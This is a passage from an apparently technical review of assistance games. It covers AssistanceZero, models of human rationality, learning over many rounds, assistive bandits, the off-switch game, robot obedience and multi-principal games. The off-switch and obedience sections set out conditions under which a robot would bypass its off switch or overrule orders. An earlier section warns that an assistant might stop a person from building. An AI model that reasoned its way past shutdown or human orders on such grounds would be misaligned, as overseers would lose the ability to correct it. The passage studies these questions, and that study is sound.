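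Both players gain 1 point for every correct placement or removal and lose 1 for every incorrect one. Some help, such as digging out the foundation once the person has marked its outline, requires almost no knowledge of θ, but decorating the house requires a lot.

The researchers simplified the game to an assistance POMDP by fixing a model of how people build and looking for the assistant's best response to it. They first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a model-free reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy by trial and error without learning to predict what happens next. PPO failed completely because the reward is very noisy: it depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the house is often wrong. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learned to build almost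 nothing.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but then the players no longer share a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

### How AssistanceZero works

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman level at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know what each move leads to and what it earns. In an assistance game both depend on θ, so AssistanceZero has to predict them. Its network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs:

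- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- a probability for each kind of block at each location in the finished house
- a probability for each action the person might take next

To choose an action, the assistant repeats the following search many times:

1. Starting from the present, it picks an assistant action, favouring those that have done well so far, those the network recommends and those it has rarely tried.
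2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions and works out the next state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.
4. It continues from the new state until it reaches a situation it hasn't searched before, and asks the network for a new set of predictions there.
5. It uses the result to update the value of every action along the way.

It then prefers the actions it has tried most often. Suppose a location is empty and the network gives a probability of 0.7 to stone, 0.2 to nothing and 0.1 to wood. Placing stone has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ignoring later effects, a block is worth placing only if its probability is above one half.

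The network gives separate probabilities for each location rather than a full belief about the house, so it can't represent that two walls will either both be stone or both be wood. The separate probabilities are still enough to compute the average reward, because the reward is a sum over locations. Unlike QMDP, the search can account for the value of information, since the network makes new predictions after each imagined human action.

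During training, the assistant plays many games with the human model. The network learns to recommend the actions that the search favoured and to predict the actual rewards, houses and human actions. The training program has access to the house design, although the assistant doesn't. An extra penalty stops the network's predictions from drifting towards the houses it was trained on most recently. In tests, the full assistant built 25% of the house, compared with 18% without this penalty and none without the network's memory of earlier moves.

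Laidlaw and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 games with houses the assistants had not seen in training. The simulated person was a model trained to imitate people's recorded actions.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best of many versions | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
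| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

The trained network did just as well when it chose actions without searching. So the search mattered for training, but a finished assistant could run without it.

### Which human to train with

An assistant trained with a simulated person is useful only if it also works with real people. To build realistic models of people, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, half of which they did alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant. They compared models of three kinds. Two used reinforcement learning to maximise the reward, and one of these was close to Boltzmann rationality. Others imitated the recordings. The rest used piKL, which starts from an imitation model and searches for actions that earn more reward but are still humanlike.

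| Human model | Error in predicting real people's actions | House completed after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO, close to Boltzmann) | 12.2 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 41% |
| piKL | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people do and predicted people's actions badly. The imitation model predicted actions best but built too slowly, because each small mistake took it further from anything in the recordings. The piKL model predicted almost as well and built at nearly human speed. When the researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all the other models, the piKL models produced the best assistants and the reward-maximising ones the worst. This is a problem for methods that rely on Boltzmann rationality, including most of those described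 so far.

### Against imitation, and with real people

The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained with methods commonly used for language models. The first learned to predict a person's next action without seeing the design, as a code-completion tool does. The second started from the first and learned to imitate the experienced human assistant. With the piKL model as the simulated person, each saved only four or five of the 245 actions that the model needed when working alone. AssistanceZero saved about 66 and built 26% of the house, while the better of the other two built 3%.

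The imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of an expert assisting. A company with thousands of recordings might train a much better one. The comparison also does not include full RLHF, because it is hard to get human feedback on whether the assistant should have moved left or up.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others itself.

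This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant at a scale where exact planning is infeasible. However, the setting favoured the method in one respect, because participants could see the design as a transparent blueprint over the game and so knew θ exactly.

### Goals that people put into words

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same method to chatbots. Messages would be the actions, one language model would simulate the user, and a second would assess whether the assistant had completed the user's task. How good the assistant is would then depend on how well the first model imitates users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) evaluates simulators by training an assistant with each one and measuring how well the assistants work with real people.

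A chatbot also needs a different kind of θ, since people refine their goals as they talk. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces θ with a set of goals written in ordinary language, which can grow and shrink during the conversation. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for 12 and later add that it must be dairy-free. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. It then compares the remaining sets in pairs and picks the one in each pair that fits the conversation better. The chatbot scores each set by its share of wins, so a set with 6 points for wins and 2 for losses scores 0.75. The chatbot acts on sets that score high enough and can ask about the rest.

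In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, this method matched users' wishes better than assistants that didn't track goals explicitly. It isn't guaranteed to be optimal, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that it is. The belief can only be as accurate as the language model's estimate of what people mean.

An assistant needs to infer a person's goal at the right time as well as accurately. In *MindZero* (2026), an assistant in a grid world has to think of possible goals at every step while a person tries to put two coloured blocks together. It helps less if it settles on a goal too late, and it loses a lot if it settles too early on a wrong one. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids committing to a goal by training a coding assistant to write what will let the programmer do more, such as routine code, and to stop before it would have to guess. In a user study, programmers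 preferred this assistant to a baseline.

### Learning together over many rounds

In the methods above, planning or training happens before the assistant interacts with the person. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study what happens if both players start without a shared strategy and learn while they play. In each round, the human sees the current θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. θ can change from round to round. For example, the person might want coffee today and tea tomorrow.

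A pair of policies consists of a human action for each θ and an assistant response to each human action. With six recipes and three actions each, there are 3⁶ × 3³ = 19,683 pairs. With 20 recipes and ten actions each, there are 10³⁰. To measure how well the players do, the paper defines *assistance regret* over T rounds:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned)

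The best pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have earned the most. The players are supposed to reach a share α of its reward, and the paper sets α to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds, the target is 569, and players who earned 540 have a regret of 29.

The paper gives learning algorithms for both players whose regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4). Since this is slower than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and the players approach at least 63% of the best pair's reward. If they agree on a code before they start, the rate improves to about T^(1/2), which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. Making the average shortfall ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds at the first rate and 100 times as many at the second.

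### Why 63%

The share comes from the maximum coverage problem. Suppose a person wakes up in one of six equally common moods, and a robot can make one of three breakfasts. Breakfast A suits moods 1, 2 and 3, breakfast B suits moods 4, 5 and 6, and breakfast C suits moods 2, 3, 4 and 5. The person has two buttons that only send a signal, so each button can come to stand for one breakfast. The best choice is A and B, because together they suit every mood. A greedy method picks C first because it suits the most moods. Adding either A or B then covers only one more mood, so the method covers five of the six.

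With three breakfasts it's easy to check every pair, but with 100 breakfasts and 20 buttons there are about 5 × 10²⁰ combinations. A greedy method, which adds the breakfast that helps most at each step, is fast and never falls too far short of the best combination. If there are k buttons, some breakfast in the best combination must close at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and the greedy pick closes at least as much. After k picks, the gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

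Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learning algorithm with a better share would give a fast randomised test to distinguish cases where some k breakfasts suit every mood from cases where no k breakfasts suit much more than 63% of moods. Whenever the test gave the first answer, it would be correct. This would imply that RP = NP, meaning that randomised algorithms of this kind could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which few computer scientists expect.

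In general, the human's actions also affect the reward directly, but the structure is the same. For a given θ, a set of exchanges (a human action and the assistant's response) is worth as much as its best member, because the human can choose which exchange to start. Adding an exchange therefore helps less when the set is already large. The paper uses this property to get the 63% share without searching all the pairs.

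### Learning without a shared planner

In the paper's method, the human does most of the planning. Before each round, they compute a good pair of policies from all the earlier values of θ and follow their own policy from that pair. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action. When the human reaches for the grinder, the learner for that action chooses the assistant's response and then updates on the reward.

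Each time the human changes strategy, the assistant has to relearn what the human's actions mean, so the human uses an algorithm that changes strategy only about √T times. An assistant that has to keep up with p changes loses about √(Tp). With p = √T, this gives the slower rate of T^(3/4). If the two agree on a code beforehand, the human can spell out the assistant's new policy in a short series of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to find it by trial and error.

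The guarantee requires the assistant to see the reward after every round, whereas in the original assistance game the robot's policy can't depend on past rewards. In the kitchen, someone would have to score every drink honestly. The guarantee also requires each round to be separate, so that nothing the players build in one round carries over to the next.

The values of θ may change, but not in response to what the players do. With three possible preferences and two signals, an opponent who chooses each preference after studying the players' strategies can hold them to half the available reward, while the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned at least two thirds. Real preferences do respond to events, even though no opponent chooses them. For example, a person might stop liking coffee because the robot keeps making it.

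The number of rounds needed is a further obstacle. With three actions each, the slower bound is proportional to 9 · T^(3/4) · log(3T). If the constant of proportionality were 1, this bound would fall below the total available reward only after more than a billion rounds. With a shared code, it would take several million. A household that makes three drinks a day would never play enough rounds to get any guarantee from the theorem. However, these are worst-case bounds, and according to the paper their dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so actual players could learn much faster.

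### What each method asks of the person

| | Modified Bellman update | AssistanceZero | Learning over many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person has to act | By a known rule, based on how the robot will respond to each action | Much like the people in the recordings | By running a prescribed algorithm |
| What the robot sees while helping | The person's actions | The person's actions | The person's actions and the reward |
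| What supports it | A proof of optimality if the model of the person is right | A study with 16 people | A proof of about 63% in the long run |

Following the prescribed algorithm is the hardest of these requirements for the person to meet. People won't recompute a pair of policies themselves, although a program acting for them could. The assistant has more flexibility, since it can use any learner that keeps up with changes as quickly as possible. Malik and colleagues' method requires less of people because it allows them to make mistakes, but they still have to anticipate the robot's response.

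AssistanceZero requires the least effort from the person because its designers record people beforehand and train a human model on the recordings. But it loses part of the game's appeal, because the model corrects the assistant in ways the recorded people did and doesn't generate new ways to teach this particular assistant. If a user starts placing a red block to mean "stop building here", the training gives the assistant no reason to stop.

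## When the robot's model of the human is wrong

Every robot described so far relies on some model of how people act on what they want, and no model fits everyone. For example, the assistant's model of people doesn't account for a user who places a red block to mean "stop building here." A robot can also mistake a person who is simply doing a task for a teacher, misjudge how reliable people are, overlook something they care about, or assume that they already know what they like.

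### How noisy is this person?

Suppose the person in the kitchen wants coffee and has a β of 1, so they reach for the grinder 73% of the time and the kettle 27%. The designer doesn't know β and has to guess it. To compare guesses, we can give the robot a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the truth. The penalty is 0 if the robot is certain of the truth, and it grows without limit as the robot becomes certain of something false.

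| Assumed β | Belief in coffee after a reach for the grinder | Belief in coffee after a reach for the kettle | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the person) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 2.69 |

A robot whose β is three times too low still does better than if it had ignored the person, but one whose β is three times too high does worse than ignoring them. The person occasionally reaches for the wrong thing, and a robot with a high β loses out because it treats that reach as near-proof that they want tea.

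In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this. When someone makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under their true reward shrinks exponentially as the robot's assumed β grows. The true reward remains among the best explanations at any assumed β if the person never makes mistakes. The researchers therefore advise designers who can't measure β to guess low.

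Guessing β too low can still lose reward. The kitchen robot has a third option worth 1.8 whichever drink the person wants. If the person's β is 3 and the robot assumes 1, it takes this option, although copying the person would have been worth 1.95. If the person's β is 1 and the robot assumes 3, it copies them and gets 1.73 instead of 1.8, which is a smaller loss.

A better approach is to measure β by asking people to act on a goal that the robot already knows. If we tell someone to make coffee and they reach for the grinder 15 times out of 20, the β that fits best is ln(15/5), or about 1.1. Ghosal and colleagues did this with four known reward functions and five pieces of feedback on each. They fitted β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops, since a person may find it easy to compare two paths and hard to steer a robot arm. In simulation, robots with a fitted β learned about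 as well as robots given the true β. When the simulated people were very noisy, fitting β worked much better than assuming β = 1. Fitting β also helped in a study with real people.

The value of β also affects which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. At low values, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, even when people were equally reliable at both, while the reverse was true at higher values. A robot that always starts with demonstrations and then refines its belief with comparisons, as Palan and colleagues' robot did, may therefore be starting with the less informative kind.

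### Mistakes with a pattern

A model with a single β treats all mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. For example, people give too much weight to the near future or overestimate their control over chance events. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) modeled such biases by changing the Bellman update used in planning, one part at a time. Lowering the discount factor simulates a short-sighted person. Inflating the probability of good outcomes simulates an optimist. Replacing the sum of rewards with their maximum simulates someone who cares only about the best moment.

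They expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. But in small random decision problems, every type of bias except one had some setting at which the person's behaviour told the robot *more* than rational behaviour did, provided the robot knew the bias. (The exception distorted how people perceive gains and losses.)

A simulated driving task shows how this can happen. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two cars whether they care a lot or a little about speed, so the robot learns almost nothing from watching. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed swerves off the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges. The driver's behaviour gave the robot about one bit of information about the reward when the driver planned three steps ahead, but less than a hundredth of a bit when the driver planned seven steps ahead.

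Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. Someone who prefers coffee and never makes mistakes always reaches for the grinder, however slight the preference. Someone who sometimes makes mistakes reaches for the kettle more often when the preference is slight, so the robot can infer the strength of the preference from how often this happens.

The robot benefits from a bias only if it models the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the robot assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, its beliefs could end up worse than if it had learned nothing. In one grid, a person walked to a small reward nearby because they couldn't see far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The robot concluded that the small reward was almost as large as the other.

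This need not conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that a Boltzmann model with a fitted β helps even when people's mistakes are systematic. A β of 10 makes the robot treat biased choices as almost optimal, while a fitted β would probably be lower and make it more cautious. Caution limits the harm, but to recover the extra information in the bias, the robot needs at least a rough model of it. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a robot that modelled the person as short-sighted but got the details wrong.

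These people were all simulated, each with one known bias, whereas real people have several at once. Whether a robot can tell someone's biases from their preferences by watching them is a separate problem.

### Features the robot lacks

Even with a perfect model of human error, a robot can't learn that someone cares about a feature it doesn't represent. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. If the robot doesn't represent distance to people, but her push also moves the arm closer to the table, the robot will infer that she wants the arm near the table.

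Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, which extends that work, estimate β anew for each push. They assume that people don't like to waste effort. If someone wants the arm lower, they should push it more or less straight down. If they push mostly sideways, they were probably trying to do something else. The estimate is

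β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the person's push and u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The number of dimensions of the push is k, and λ sets how much people mind the effort.

Suppose height is the only feature in a robot arm's model, a push has two dimensions, and λ = 1. Someone pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 1, so ‖u‖² = 10. A push straight down with a force of 3 would have lowered the arm just as much, so ‖u\*‖² = 9 and β̂ = 2/(2 × 1) = 1. If they instead push down with a force of 1 and sideways with a force of 3, ‖u‖² is still 10, but ‖u\*‖² = 1 and β̂ = 2/(2 × 9) = 0.11. The lower β̂ indicates that height explains the second push poorly.

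To interpret these values, the researchers recorded people making corrections for a known purpose, and fitted how β̂ varies when the arm knows the relevant feature and when it doesn't. The arm can then calculate the probability w that its features explain a new push. It updates its weights as in Bajcsy and colleagues' method, except that it multiplies the change by w:

θ̂_new = θ̂ + αw(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

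In the earlier mug example, one push changed the weight on height by −0.6. With w = 0.1, the same push would change it by only −0.06.

Twelve people tested this on a real arm that carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the arm had no feature for what they had to correct. In those tasks, estimating β led to significantly lower regret than keeping it fixed (p = 0.001). When the arm did have the feature, there was no difference in regret, so the extra caution did no measurable harm. Participants also noticed less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they didn't feel that the arm understood them better or completed the task better. This makes sense, because an arm that ignores a push its features can't explain doesn't learn what the person wanted, though it could stop and ask.

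Bobu and colleagues applied the same idea to demonstrations, with a joint belief over θ and β. When people carried a cup so that it stayed away from their clothes, and the arm had no feature for this, the arm usually gave every θ a low β and favoured none. But from one starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided a laptop. The arm had a feature for the laptop, and it became confident that people cared about avoiding the laptop. Adding features would make such coincidences more likely, because a wrong explanation will more often fit when there are more possible explanations. The researchers suggest collecting more varied demonstrations, since a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit them all.

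### People who are still learning what they like

Most of the methods assume that the person knows θ. But someone who has just bought a coffee machine may not know which of four roasts they like best, and has to find out by drinking them. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this situation. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose average payoffs they don't know. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

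1. The person asks for an arm.
2. The robot pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees the payoff, but the robot doesn't.

The robot therefore has to learn from the person's requests, while the person learns from what the robot gives them.

A robot can easily help people who know what they like and only make occasional random mistakes. If it gives them whatever they have asked for most often, its expected total loss stays finite however long they interact. The same strategy can fail permanently with someone who is still learning what they like. Suppose they try a new coffee roast, get a disappointing cup and go back to their old one. The robot sees a growing majority of requests for the old roast and keeps making it, so they never find out that the new one is better on most mornings.

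A better robot makes every roast occasionally, and less often over time, but otherwise makes the one the person has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that this robot's average loss per round shrinks to zero if the person most often asks for the roast with the best average reward so far. The person doesn't have to explore well, because the robot explores for them.

They also give a lower bound on the information the person's requests must carry for any team to succeed. With N arms, if the robot picks a wrong arm with probability at most f, the requests must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits about which arm is best. For four roasts and an error rate of 5%, that is 0.9 bits.

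This explains the paper's most surprising result, that people who do better alone are not always easier to help. Suppose a person asks for the same arm again after a win and a different one after a loss. This simple strategy does poorly on its own because the person abandons even the best arm after every loss. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last payoff was a win. It can therefore play as though it saw the payoffs itself, and the team can in theory do as well as the best possible player.

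The researchers trained robots to help simulated people in a 50-round task with four arms, each paying 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

| The person's strategy | Robot knows the strategy | Robot assumes the person already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Favour arms that could plausibly be good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
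| Usually pick the best arm so far, otherwise a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Pick each arm with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Near-optimal play (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the robot's help, a player using the win-stay strategy lost 3.5 points compared with always pulling the best arm, close to the 3.2 that the near-optimal player lost alone. The near-optimal player did slightly worse with the robot because the robot's training was only approximate. For four of the five strategies, a robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no robot.

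The win-stay strategy works so well partly because the robot can overrule bad requests, so they do no harm. The strategy was less attractive in versions where the person's choices take effect. In one of those versions, the robot decided each round whether to pull an arm or let the person do it. It learned to try the arms first so that the person could find out about them, then watch what the person chose, and then keep pulling the arm that seemed best.

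### Inferring biases during the task

Those robots had a fixed model of the person's strategy. The advising assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* instead updates a joint belief about the person's reward and biases while it helps. It mostly advises by suggesting an action for the person to consider. In the assistant's model, the person first thinks of their own action, then compares it with the suggestion and usually takes the better one. So a mistaken suggestion does little harm, unless a bias makes the person accept bad advice.

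The assistant needs to account for biases because they can make people reject good advice. In one experiment, simulated tourists plan day trips by choosing from 100 sights. Some have an anchoring bias and won't consider adding anything more than 500 metres from their current route. Suppose the assistant suggests a museum 800 metres away. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the tourist liking the museum and, independently, 0.5 to the tourist having the bias. An unbiased tourist rejects the suggestion with probability 0.1 if they would like the museum and 0.9 if they wouldn't. A biased tourist always rejects it.

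If the tourist says no, an assistant that ignores the bias lowers its belief that they would like the museum from 0.5 to 0.1. One that models the bias lowers it only to

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) / [(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9)] = 0.37

It can suggest the museum again once the route passes closer.

In another experiment, the assistant advised simulated managers who overestimated or underestimated demand for their products. With its advice, they earned 185.5 on average, compared with 123.7 without it and 187.6 for an automated system that was given the true reward. When the assistant assumed a particular bias instead of inferring it, the managers earned less. None of the experiments tested what happens when the assistant's general model of how people decide is wrong.

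A robot can also affect people's skill at a task. If a drone pilot's copilot corrects every mistake, the pilot may never improve. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a coach to maximize how well the learner would fly alone. The learner wants to fly well now, even with help, so the two don't share a reward and this isn't an assistance game. The coach keeps a belief about the learner's skill and blends an expert's controls with the learner's, giving less help when a mistake would be instructive. During training, simulated learners follow a Boltzmann rule whose β rises with skill.

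The researchers tested the coach on 33 people in a drone-racing simulator, split equally between this coach and two alternatives. After about 40 minutes of practice, unassisted lap times had fallen by 27.9% with the new coach (p = 0.005), 11.3% with a coach that reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and 6.2% with a copilot that intervened as little as possible. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The differences between the groups were not significant (p between 0.09 and 0.16), so the study is encouraging but doesn't establish that the new coach is better.

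### The off switch

An off switch protects people from a robot with a wrong model, as long as the robot doesn't disable it. Even without a survival instinct, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable the switch, since it can't fetch coffee after being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that is unsure of the person's reward would leave the switch alone.

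The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately, without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a game in which the action's value is first drawn at random, and only the person sees it.

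Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.8 and −3 otherwise. Acting immediately is worth

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1.0

A perfectly rational person would allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. The extra 0.6 is the loss the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

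Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at a rate ε, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 2 × (1 − ε) + 0.2 × (−3) × ε = 1.6 − 2.2ε

This is more than 1.0 when ε is below 0.6/2.2, or about 27%. Above that, the robot expects to do better by ignoring the switch. The threshold depends heavily on how confident the robot is:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Worth of acting | Worth of deferring to a perfect person | Deferring is best if the error rate is below |
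|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |

A robot that is completely certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring to a person, and loses something if the person ever makes a mistake. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

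A constant error rate is also somewhat pessimistic, because people are less likely to make serious mistakes than minor ones. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the person would allow the good action 88% of the time and the bad one 5% of the time, so deferring would be worth 1.38. At β = 0.4, deferring would be worth 0.97, and the robot would act instead.

The robot's decision depends on its estimate of the person's error rate. If it estimates 30% when the true rate is 5%, it bypasses the switch and gets 1.0 on average instead of 1.49. If it estimates 5% when the true rate is 30%, it defers and gets 0.94 instead of 1.0. This complicates the advice to guess β low. A low β keeps the robot unsure of what people want, which makes it more willing to defer. But it also makes the robot expect more mistakes in how they use the switch, which makes it less willing to defer.

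Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because an overly uncertain robot is bad at choosing what to propose. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. The model also covers only one decision, with the person as the only source of information. If the robot could learn about the action some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself.

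### Should robots follow orders?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a similar problem in which a person gives a series of orders and the robot decides whether to follow each one. They prove that always obeying is best only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot can do better by treating orders as evidence about θ and doing what is best for its average estimate of θ.

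For example, suppose someone with β = 1 has ordered coffee on four mornings and orders tea on the fifth. If the robot assumes that their preference never changes, it still believes with probability 0.95 that they prefer coffee. With the usual values of 2 for the right drink and 1 for the wrong one, it expects 1.95 from making coffee and 1.05 from making tea, so by its model it should disobey. But if the person just felt like tea that day, the order was right, and the robot overrules it because it assumes that preferences don't change.

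Milli and colleagues find that how likely a robot is to obey depends on the method it uses. A maximum-likelihood robot acts on the single θ that makes the orders so far most probable. It follows the first order if some θ makes that order the best choice, provided the designer lets θ be large enough. No other robot that acts on an estimate of θ is more obedient on the first order. The maximum-likelihood robot also takes the same actions if its β is wrong, because its estimate of θ grows or shrinks to compensate, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The robot that is best under a correct model can act differently if its β is wrong.

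Errors about features can make a robot either less or more obedient. Suppose someone orders a robot to take the long way round because the floor is wet. If the robot has no feature for wet floors, it treats the order as a mistake and takes the short way. A robot with extra, irrelevant features can explain more orders and so follows more of them. The researchers therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few, if the aim is to err towards obedience. This advice is in tension with Bobu and colleagues' warning that a richer set of features makes wrong explanations easier to find. An extra feature may lead the robot to follow an order for the wrong reason, which does no harm at the time but could mislead the robot in a different room.

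A maximum-likelihood robot can also check whether its model is missing a feature. It should follow nearly every first order, so if its estimates often favour disobeying at the start, a feature is probably missing and the robot should obey. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should favour obedience while the robots' models are unreliable.

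### Several people with different rewards

A robot that works for several people may have to choose between them, which gives each person a reason to influence its choice. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise some combination of everyone's rewards, such as the sum. Each person cares only about their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

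Suppose three housemates share a robot that makes one drink for everyone. Each housemate first makes a drink while the robot watches, and the robot then makes the most popular one, breaking ties at random. Ana makes coffee and Ben makes tea. Cleo values juice at 0.5, tea at 0.45 and coffee at 0.05. If she makes juice, there is a three-way tie and she can expect (0.5 + 0.45 + 0.05)/3 = 0.33 from the robot's drink. If she makes tea, tea wins and she gets 0.45. She gives up 0.05 on her own drink and gains 0.12 on the robot's, so she is better off misleading the robot. A robot using ordinary IRL would conclude that tea is her favourite.

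A better voting rule can't remove this problem in general. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a deterministic rule gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then either it allows only two outcomes or one person decides everything. Fickinger and colleagues show that Gibbard's theorem applies to robots that learn from demonstrations, as long as people care little about the demonstrations themselves. They also computed one person's best response to another in a small grid, where the robot ran a standard IRL algorithm on both people's pooled paths. When the two people's rewards conflicted, the person responding did better by demonstrating a path other than their own best one.

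Demonstrations have an advantage over ballots, however, because people give up some reward when they make a misleading one. Suppose each housemate makes five drinks and the robot goes by the one they made most often. Cleo would have to make tea at least three times to pass it off as her favourite. She would lose 0.15 by doing so and gain only 0.12, so she is better off being honest. The paper proves that in such a system, honesty is everyone's best strategy if there are enough demonstrations for each decision the robot makes. A follow-up with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), reaches a similar conclusion for games in which people earn a large enough share of the reward through their own actions.

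This condition is hard to meet with a useful robot. If the robot went on to make the drinks for 100 mornings, Cleo would gain about 11.7 in total by misleading it. Each housemate would have to make more than 460 drinks before honesty became the better choice, and by then the robot would be of little use.

Honest people can still leave the robot without the information it needs. Suppose two of three housemates each get 0.51 from tea and 0.49 from juice, while the third gets 1 from juice and nothing from tea. Juice is worth 1.98 in total and tea only 1.02. But if everyone always makes their favourite, the robot sees two people make tea and one make juice every morning, so watching for longer doesn't help. Knowing the favourite is enough when there is only one, perfectly rational person, but Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several people, a robot that watches for a while and then commits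 to one option can lose a fixed amount in every later round. They propose a scheme in which the robot carries out a person's choice only if they haven't chosen it before, which encourages people to reveal their whole ranking. Even a full ranking doesn't show how much someone prefers one drink to another, so the scheme guarantees only a fraction of the best possible total, and the guarantee gets weaker as the number of options grows.

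## What human behaviour can and cannot reveal about values

Housemates who always make their favourite drink never show how strongly they prefer it, however long the robot watches. The strength of their preference isn't identifiable from that behaviour, because even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't single it out. If two reward functions predict exactly the same data, the robot can never tell them apart, even with a perfect model of how people choose. (The literal robot's belief ceiling in the block task was a small case of this, since one move fitted both shapes.)

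### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

A constant reward, such as Ng and Russell's example of zero everywhere, fits anything a perfectly rational person might do. A Boltzmann model rules out a constant reward unless the person chooses at random, but other ambiguities remain.

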